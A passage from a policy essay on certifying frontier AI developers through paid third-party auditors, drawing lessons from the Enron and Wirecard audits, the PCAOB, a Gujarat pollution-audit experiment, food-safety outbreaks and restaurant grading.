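- Which developers volunteer, and whether they then change. If only careful companies apply, a badge may help customers find them without making any company safer. If careless ones apply and pass, it could do harm.
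- How quickly criteria go out of date. Fathom's Andrew Freedman expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods, whereas rules fixed in law would fall behind. Competition could also push verifiers toward methods that are merely cheap.
- Whether anyone can measure a developer's safety, and whether the measurements would still mean anything once developers prepared for them. If not, better-paid or more independent certifiers would only produce inaccurate results more honestly.
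- Whether anyone controls the certifiers. Most proposals let an official revoke a certifier's license, but Ball concedes that this would be expensive, and the California analysis doubted that the attorney general could monitor certifiers continuously.

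## What financial auditing shows about auditors paid by the companies they check

Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts every year, and they pay the firms that audit them. AI developers would choose and pay their auditors in much the same way under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. Accountants have worked under this arrangement for generations, so their record is a good place to look for its effects.

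### What an audit promises

The company's managers prepare its financial statements. The auditor then gathers evidence on whether they are accurate, for instance by asking banks to confirm balances, counting stock in a warehouse, and tracing recorded sales back to contracts and payments. A large company has millions of transactions, so the auditor checks samples and concentrates on the places where an error or fraud would matter most. If the evidence supports the statements, the auditor issues an "unqualified" opinion, meaning that they are fair in all material respects.

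The current US standard is *AS 1000* (2024), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors. It requires "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditor must not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest, and must decline to give an opinion or resign if the evidence is insufficient.

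A clean audit opinion leaves some chance of undetected fraud, and it covers only the financial statements. A badly run company can pass its audit by reporting its losses accurately, just as an AI developer with a weak safety framework could pass an audit of whether it followed that framework.

The same standard requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance." The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts, including that the client pays the auditor, would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment.

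### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts year after year. More than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and $70 billion in investors' wealth disappeared, according to the opening statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing.

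In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. One participant recorded that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and soon after the meeting Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

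A committee of Enron's board later found evidence that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). Andersen had earned $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships. C.E. Andrews, an Andersen managing partner, called the committee's report a "self-review" meant to shift blame from Enron's leaders. He had reason to object, since the board had approved some of the arrangements.

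Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose even without the consulting work that many people blamed. One case cannot establish that money was the cause, because auditors can also miss a fraud through carelessness or because the client deceives them. The treatment of Bass is the best evidence that the client's wishes affected the audit.

Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and collapsed. Keeping Enron happy was a terrible choice for a firm with about 85,000 employees, but it may have looked better to the Houston partners, for whom Enron was an enormous client. An AI audit firm could have the same problem if the team that examines a developer depends on that developer for its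 bonuses.

### What the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, stopped audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Audit firms may still give a client tax advice if its audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves. The act also made that committee, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

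The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must now hand over to colleagues after five years, which limits how attached they can become to a client. But the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so the new partner still has a valuable account to protect.

The act also created the PCAOB, which Brundage and colleagues use as the model for their proposed overseer of AI auditors. It is a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and punishes violations. Public companies and securities brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the auditors do not pay their own inspectors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection.

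Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The reforms reduced the money at stake and added inspectors who check samples of the auditors' work.

### What the inspectors find

The most widely used measure of an audit firm's performance is its "Part I.A" deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The accounts in those audits might still be accurate. A similar finding about an AI auditor would be that it approved a developer's safeguards after reading about them but never testing them.

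*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the board published in August 2026. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and their clients make up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
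| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across firms of every size, inspectors found fault with 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024 (Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025)). For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66 percent in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these percentages, though worrying, probably overstate the problem across all audits.

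The Big Four's sudden improvement is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more suspicious. It puts the odds that random variation explains the fall from 20 to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the earlier trend pointed to 14 to 17 percent. In 2025 the board published a staff study explaining that year's progress, but it offered none for the larger gain in 2026.

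Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, first to the board and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board. The law keeps these challenges secret. The author suspects that the board removed some findings at the firms' request, but admits this is speculation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether auditors have become more careful or inspectors more lenient. A public score for AI auditors would be just as hard to interpret if disputes over it were secret.

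The PCAOB is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate took that part out. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Canadian Accountant reported. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, a cut of 9.4 percent, and reduced the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to CFO Dive. In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before Williams left and five afterward (Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026)).

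In August 2026 the PCAOB, under its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. Enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It would not make sense for an overseer of AI auditors to copy that priority, because a careless audit of a dangerous model may cause no damage before it leads to a catastrophe.

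### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had given it clean audits for years, even as journalists and investors questioned its accounts. For part of that time, EY relied on documents from a trustee who supposedly held the money in Asia, without getting confirmation directly from the bank.

Most of Sarbanes–Oxley does not apply in Germany, but the European Union had adopted its own reforms by then. They restricted consulting for audit clients and generally required large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. Wirecard still chose and paid its auditor, EY. Nobody has shown that EY went easy on Wirecard to keep its fees, and forged documents can fool an honest auditor. But an outsider who repeated a few of the most important checks might have exposed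 the fraud years earlier.

### The Gujarat experiment

The scandals and the PCAOB's figures can't isolate the effect of payment, because every audit firm in them was paid by the company it audited. Isolating it requires comparing similar companies under different payment arrangements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the results of such a comparison among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

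In 1996, Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

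The system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Taking and analyzing the measurements properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them. An honest auditor would have charged more and reported worse results.

#### How the researchers changed the audits

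The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
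- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise measurements at factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The researchers measured pollution at the factories again about six months after the last audits.

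#### What happened

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements found that only 41 percent did. Apparently because narrow passes were safer to invent, auditors placed 73 percent of the factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 percent.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than repeat measurements showed it. The new system cut that gap by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 points, so some false reporting continued.

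Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at the factories assigned to it than at those of its paying clients. Auditors who had produced misleading reports for paying clients could therefore produce more accurate ones, and the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

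The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that puts different pollutants on one scale. The drop was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

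The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but warned that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that auditors can mislead the regulator despite formal rules on certification, rotation and disqualification. Changing the auditors' incentives can fix much of this without replacing them. An AI scheme that relied on the same protections while letting developers pick their auditors would repeat an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

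The experiment is less helpful for deciding which change to copy, because Duflo and colleagues began assigning auditors, paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their measurements all at the same time. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at once for all the factories in the new system. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy. It also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

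The largest difference between auditing chimney emissions and auditing AI is how consistently auditors can measure the result. Honest, competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whereas engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might therefore reward AI auditors for guessing the consensus. Re-checks would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or whether a filter blocks a known set of requests.

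Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI for safety. An auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so reassigning auditors every year could waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

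The dirtiest factories changed because the regulator punished what honest auditors reported. If a critical AI audit leads to no fine, lost badge or lost sale, more truthful auditors may document the danger without reducing it. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit, although the law allowed the regulator to close them. A compulsory scheme has to pursue companies that skip the audit as well as those that fail it.

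### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million in future fees from Larkspur, the imaginary AI developer, but would lose the client by reporting honestly. A lenient report would keep the client, with a 5 percent chance of being exposed. If the penalty for exposure is *P*, the expected penalty is 0.05 × *P*, which outweighs the fees only if *P* is more than $200 million.

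The PCAOB imposed a total of $17.6 million in penalties over audits in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research. The damage to a firm's reputation can be far greater, as it was for Andersen. But an AI evaluator worth $30 million cannot lose more than $30 million. Even if exposure would destroy it, leniency would remain profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeded one in three.

The example assumes that an auditor always loses its client by reporting honestly. If a critical report had only a 30 percent chance of losing the client, the auditor's expected loss would be $3 million, and a penalty above $60 million would be enough. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result barely changes the calculation, because the auditor is tempted by next year's contract.

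If a government office assigned the auditor and Larkspur could not dismiss it, a lenient report would no longer protect future fees. The auditor could still save money, say $200,000, by doing less work. The table shows the penalty needed to cancel out each temptation, with and without re-checks that raise the chance of exposure to 25 percent.

| Who chooses the auditor | Gain from leniency | Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed |
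|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur, no re-checks | $10 million | 5% | $200 million |
| Larkspur, with re-checks | $10 million | 25% | $40 million |
| Government office, no re-checks | $200,000 | 5% | $4 million |
| Government office, with re-checks | $200,000 | 25% | $800,000 |

In this example, assigning auditors cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of 50, and re-checks cut it by a factor of five. The sums are invented, but the difference would be large whenever a client's future business is worth much more than the cost of doing an audit properly.

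Larkspur might instead secretly promise the auditor $2 million in consulting work. That would raise the necessary penalty to $40 million without re-checks, or $8 million with them. A scheme that assigns auditors therefore still needs to limit their consulting work for the companies they examine and their ability to take jobs there.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor.

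Pooling the fees, as ARI proposes, is probably the easiest change. Cost need not be a serious obstacle. A $1 million audit for each of six developers would cost $6 million a year, while public companies and brokers are paying $306 million to support the PCAOB in 2026. But pooling does little if each developer still picks its auditor, because auditors known for leniency would still attract work.

Having the government assign auditors deals with that problem directly. Officials could draw names at random from a list of accredited auditors, which would also make it harder for a politician to send a hostile auditor to a developer that had fallen out of favor. But the list may be too short for a random draw. If only two organizations can test a model for biological risks and one of them helped design the developer's safeguards, only one is left to choose. A government could begin by assigning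 auditors only in the areas where it has several to choose from.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay for some of the harm if an auditor misses a danger. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers natural customers for audits. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to cover. If its policy pays at most $500 million, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion one. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that wanted Larkspur's business might choose an undemanding auditor. Insurance seems better suited to common, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that frontier safety laws address.

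Buyers of AI services, rather than developers, could pay the auditors. Credit ratings offer some evidence on this, because some agencies charge the companies they rate while others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. But a public badge is useful only if everyone can see the result, and buyers have little reason to pay for an audit that everyone can read.

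A fixed term would be less disruptive. A developer could appoint an auditor for four years, with no right to dismiss it early or renew it afterward. The auditor would have time to learn the company's systems and wouldn't need to please the developer to keep its contract. It might still be lenient to attract other developers as clients, so this works best if someone other than the developer appoints the auditor. When Congress was considering reform in 2002, three former SEC chairmen argued for requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress only required audit firms to rotate the partners on each audit.

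Standard fee schedules could also help, particularly against price-cutting like that among Gujarat's auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors could still collect a minimum fee without doing the work, so their audits would also need re-checks.

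Evaluators may go easy on a developer to keep their access to its models. A legal right of access for whichever auditor the government assigns would help with this problem, but changing who pays would not.

The evidence favors assigning auditors for several years at a time, paying them from a common fund, and doing surprise re-checks of a sample of their work. If a legislature will accept only one change, re-checks are probably the most practical first step, because they need few additional auditors and would show how serious the problem is.

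### What to measure in AI audits

ARI's idea of having the government assign a second auditor alongside the one the developer chose would produce useful evidence. If the chosen auditors regularly approved safeguards that the assigned ones rejected, letting developers choose would be a likely cause of the disagreement. If both approved the same safeguards and those later failed, the tests would more likely be the problem.

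Planting flaws for auditors to find would help a regulator tell leniency from a lack of skill. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange for a developer to remove some test records or weaken a safeguard on a model that nobody outside the company can use. An auditor who mentioned the flaw in working notes but not in the final report would have gone easy on the client, while one who mentioned it in neither would probably have missed it.

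Regulators could detect manipulated test scores the way manipulation was detected in Gujarat, by looking for results clustered just below a threshold. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of cyberattack tasks. If reported scores cluster at 45 to 49 percent while scores on repeat tests range from 30 to 70 percent, somebody is probably adjusting the results. Regulators should also record whether developers keep hiring auditors who criticize them.

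There are too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment on them alone. With three in each group, one unusually careless company could determine the result. A study would need to include smaller developers, perhaps through a state program such as Connecticut's, and cover several years. If re-checks overturned 2 of every 100 favorable findings by developer-chosen auditors, changing who pays auditors might not be worth the trouble. If they overturned 29, the government should not base a badge on those findings.

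## What food safety shows about passing grades and real hazards

Food plants, like public companies, often pay the private auditors who grade them. But when a food auditor misses a hazard, people can fall ill within weeks, and laboratories can often trace the illness to one plant. This makes food safety a good field in which to check whether high grades go with fewer accidents.

### Plans, private audits and government inspectors

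Food safety depends first on the company. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA), which took effect in 2011, most US food plants must write a plan that identifies likely hazards and sets a control for each. At a peanut plant, salmonella is an obvious hazard and roasting is the main control. The plan would set a minimum roasting temperature and time, require a worker to record both for every batch, and specify what to do with a batch that falls short. Staff would also swab the surfaces that peanuts touch after roasting, where they can pick up bacteria again. An AI developer's safety framework has a similar purpose, but developers agree far less on what it should contain.

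Supermarkets and large food manufacturers cannot visit every supplier, so they also require each one to pass a private audit before they will buy from it. The auditor tours the plant, reads its records and scores it against a checklist. A supplier with a bad score can lose a customer, but the auditor cannot close the plant.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most food except meat, poultry and some egg products, and enforces the law through inspections and recalls, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on April 29, 2026* (2026). Before the Food Safety Modernization Act, the FDA could generally only ask a company to recall contaminated food, but it can now order a recall.

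Food buyers rely on private audits largely because the government checks so few suppliers. The FDA made 7,851 domestic inspections and 487 foreign inspection trips for its food and veterinary programs in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025). The FDA's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2025) estimates that about 200,000 foreign plants and farms offer food for import. That is about one trip for every 410 exporters, although an inspector may visit several on the same trip.

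### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to companies that made crackers, cookies and ice cream. In 2008 a private auditor, AIB, gave the company's plant in Plainview, Texas, a certificate for "superior" quality. Salmonella turned up there the next year, as 6abc reported. AIB also rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2008. Kellogg relied on AIB's reports from Blakely, and its chief executive told Congress that they mentioned none of the salmonella or hygiene problems that regulators later found, according to Supermarket News.

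AIB's auditor did not test the Blakely plant for salmonella, because the audit did not require it. The New York Times reported in March 2009 that he was an expert in fresh produce, had less than a day to check the whole plant, and arrived on a date the company knew in advance.

The FDA opened a criminal investigation after determining that Peanut Corporation had released products that tested positive for salmonella, according to CIDRAP's *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak*. An auditor could have found these results without taking any samples, by getting every result directly from the laboratories the company used. Georgia responded in 2009 with a law requiring food makers to report positive tests to the state within 24 hours. An AI auditor should likewise collect all of a developer's test results, including unpublished results from tests that the developer abandoned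 or repeated.

Nestlé did its own audits of Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier both times (CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009)). Nestlé would have put the peanuts in its own products, so it had good reason to inspect carefully. AIB's president, James Munyon, said that another auditor had also given Peanut Corporation a glowing report in 2008 (Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009)). This partly defends AIB, but it also suggests that the weakness lay in this kind of audit and not just in one auditor.

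The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 714 illnesses in 46 states and linked the outbreak to nine deaths. Kellogg alone recalled more than 7 million cases of food, at a cost of $65 million to $70 million. The Department of Agriculture suspended Peanut Corporation from government contracts (Carvajal, 2009, *USDA Acts Against Peanut Corporation of America; FDA Testifies Before Congress*), and the company went bankrupt.

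In 2014 a federal jury convicted the company's president, Stewart Parnell, of crimes including conspiracy and fraud. Employees had shipped peanut products with fabricated laboratory certificates. A judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison, his brother Michael, a food broker, to 20 years, and the quality manager, Mary Wilkerson, to five years for obstructing justice. Prosecutors did not charge AIB, whose main punishment was that Costco stopped accepting its audits.

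### Jensen Farms

On July 25, 2011, an auditor from Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the auditing company Primus Labs, inspected the Colorado plant where Jensen Farms washed and packed cantaloupes. He gave the plant 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating, the same rating an auditor from his firm had given it a year earlier, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, writes in *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak* that the first people fell ill within days of the inspection.

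The auditor found three "major deficiencies," according to a news report quoted in SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds*. He also noted questionable methods without deducting points for them (Quality Assurance Magazine's *Jensen Farms Scored High on Private Audit Just Prior to Outbreak*). The farm had recently begun rinsing its melons in fresh water without a disinfectant, which could spread bacteria from one melon to others.

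In 2009 the FDA published draft guidance on handling melons, but Bio Food Safety did not consider it in the audit, according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*. Although the guidance was not legally binding, FDA officials who visited the plant said that following it could have prevented the outbreak, according to Just Food. Retailers had been treating the score as evidence that the melons were safe. However, a representative of an auditing company told congressional investigators that audits are not intended to help clients improve their food safety standards (Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012)).

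The auditor did not test the plant for bacteria either. FDA investigators swabbed 39 places in the plant that September, and 13 of the swabs carried listeria matching strains from the outbreak. After the outbreak, Primus Labs and the FDA said that retailers would start requiring auditors to take such samples.

By the CDC's final count, 147 people in 28 states fell ill and 33 died. One woman had a miscarriage. Eric and Ryan Jensen, the brothers who owned the farm, pleaded guilty in 2013 to misdemeanor charges of selling contaminated food. A judge gave each of them five years' probation, including six months of home detention, and ordered each to pay $150,000. Prosecutors did not charge the auditors, but victims sued Primus Labs along with the distributor and retailers, and settled confidentially. Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* described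 an imaginary photograph of the farmers, the distributor, the auditing company and its subcontractor standing in a circle, each pointing at another. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of that confusion by making an IVO responsible for its subcontractors' work.

Under the auditors' scoring system, a plant could also earn most of its points for things like tidy records, clean restrooms and pest traps, which hid a serious gap in how it washed its melons. An AI developer could likewise score well with excellent governance documents but weak safeguards against its models helping with biological weapons. Certifiers should therefore automatically refuse a developer that has any of a short list of failures, whatever its total score.

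### Reading records and testing the product

Both auditors mainly looked at the plants' appearance and records, and did not measure contamination. An AI auditor could do the equivalent of a paper audit by checking that a test record and a director's signature exist, or the equivalent of a product test by asking the model for malware in many different ways and seeing what it produces.

Testing the product also has limits. If 1 percent of the jars in a batch contain salmonella, a laboratory that tests 60 jars at random has a 55 percent chance of missing the contamination (0.99 to the 60th power). It would have to test about 300 jars to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one contaminated jar. Testing also destroys the jar, so nobody can test them all. A good peanut plant therefore relies mainly on controlling the roaster and uses tests to check that the control is working.

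The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen malware requests, the tester can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. But if it receives 100,000 such requests a day, it could still comply with several hundred. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, so a tester has to look deliberately for weak points. However, a tester can run thousands of tests on identical copies of a model, whereas a food laboratory uses up the samples it tests.

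A certifier needs evidence from both tests and inspections, which is why ARI wants them used together. The Jensen Farms auditor could have reviewed the cleaning schedule thoroughly without learning that listeria was growing on the equipment. A single clean swab would have been little evidence that the farm would keep the equipment clean through the harvest.

### The federal program for certifying foreign plants

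FSMA also created a government-backed certification program, which resembles the proposals for AI badges more closely than ordinary food audits do. The FDA recognizes accreditors, which accredit the certifiers that audit and certify foreign food plants. The FDA could also accredit certifiers directly but had not done so by July 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

A certificate has only two official uses, and neither gives shoppers a badge to look for. The FDA can require one before it admits a food it considers risky, and an importer needs certificates for its foreign suppliers to join the Voluntary Qualified Importer Program, which speeds shipments through the border. Certification does not cover American plants, so it would not have applied to Peanut Corporation or Jensen Farms.

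Even before the program began, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, warned in 2012 that the FDA would have trouble judging auditors' competence, preventing conflicts of interest, and deciding how closely to oversee everyone involved. The rules that the FDA issued in 2015 address many of these worries. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015):

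- The company gives a 30-day operating schedule, and the auditor arrives unannounced on some day within it.
- The same individual generally cannot audit a plant again for 13 months.
- The auditor may check whether a company has fixed a problem but may not advise it on how to do so.
- The certifier sends its report to the FDA within 45 days, even if it refuses the certificate.
- A certificate lasts no more than 12 months.
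- The FDA may audit a certified plant itself, without the certifier present.

An auditor who discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health must notify the FDA immediately, and the certifier tells the company only at the same time or afterward. This duty applies even during a "consultative" audit, which a company orders for its own use to prepare for the real one. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to refer only imminent catastrophes, and would give it 72 hours to do so. The food rule is better suited to early warnings, but it may discourage some companies from ordering a practice audit.

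The rules are weaker on testing. An auditor must take samples only "where appropriate" or when the FDA requires it, so a plant could earn a certificate without anyone swabbing its equipment. If the auditor takes samples, an accredited laboratory must analyze them.

The program started slowly and has stayed small. The FDA recognized the first accreditor in January 2018, according to the FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program*. The first certifier, Perry Johnson Registrars Food Safety, was accredited that September (Labs, 2018), more than seven years after FSMA became law. For fiscal year 2026, the agency expected at most nine importers in the faster-entry program, seven of them returning. The number of certificates could be larger because one importer may need them for several suppliers, but the FDA does not appear to publish a total.

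In its paperwork estimates, the FDA assumes 25 accreditors, 208 certifiers and 75 exporters a year that need a certificate for risky food. These are planning assumptions, not counts of participants. Seventy-five would be fewer than one in every 2,600 exporters.

A likely reason for the low demand is that most exporters can already satisfy their customers with an ordinary private audit, whose results do not go to the government. Very few of them apparently think faster entry is worth the extra scrutiny. The official fees, $9,620 a year for an importer and $3,122 for a certifier, do not explain the low demand. AI developers may also decline a badge if it brings them only a modest benefit and sends bad results straight to a regulator.

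The program was still operating in July 2026, when the FDA (2026) announced its next fees. That April, Representative Michael Rulli, an Ohio Republican, had introduced a bill to open the program to American plants. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Third-Party Certification and Inspection Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would also let the FDA consider certificates when deciding which plants to inspect first. The prospect of fewer inspections would probably attract more companies, but this change would improve safety only if certified plants are less dangerous than others. Otherwise, the FDA would be sending its inspectors away from plants that need them.

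### What affects the number of violations an auditor reports

Research on factory audits helps explain why a grade may reflect the auditor as much as the plant. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed a large auditing firm's checks on whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions. According to Human Rights Watch, the data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

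Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. Auditors were not assigned to factories at random, so differences between the factories could explain some of these results. A higher count of violations is also not always more accurate. But a factory's conditions should not depend on who audits it, and the pattern across so many audits is hard to dismiss.

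The finding on repeat visits suggests that auditors may become less critical as they get to know an AI company. Yet METR's researchers at Anthropic are useful partly because they will come to know the company well. Keeping a team in place while adding one or two new members each year would preserve most of that knowledge. The new members could write down their concerns before discussing them with the others.

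Even trained government inspectors can disagree about what they see. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who told lawmakers that tests before release are not enough, ran an experiment with the health department for Seattle and King County, in Washington State. Pairs of food inspectors visited establishments together, scored them separately, and disagreed 60 percent of the time. *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho's 2017 article on the experiment, reports that inspectors whom he randomly assigned to these joint visits later cited 17 to 19 percent more violations when inspecting alone than other inspectors did. AI evaluators could pair up in the same way.

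### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grades are probably the best-known simple public safety badge. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing cards for restaurants to display in their windows. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the cards appeared, using differences in when cities within the county made them compulsory. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20 percent. They found that diners moving to cleaner restaurants was only part of the reason, so the restaurants themselves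 must have improved.

The result on hospital admissions has not held up. Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it in 2019 with more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began. As it faded, illness fell in Los Angeles, but it also fell in nearby counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. When the researchers treated those counties as if they had introduced grade cards too, they found the same apparent benefit, so there is little reason to credit the cards with the decline.

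Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), analyzed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so diners learned very little from the grade. In New York, a restaurant's score hardly predicted how clean it would be at a later inspection. Inspectors there also made repeat visits to settle disputed grades, which left less time for more dangerous restaurants.

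An AI badge could easily repeat San Diego's mistake, because there are few frontier developers and refusing one would embarrass everyone. If all six signatories of the White House accord earned the same badge, it would not help a hospital choose between them. It might still guarantee a minimum level of care, but only if the certifier would refuse a developer that fell below it.

### Advantages that food inspectors have

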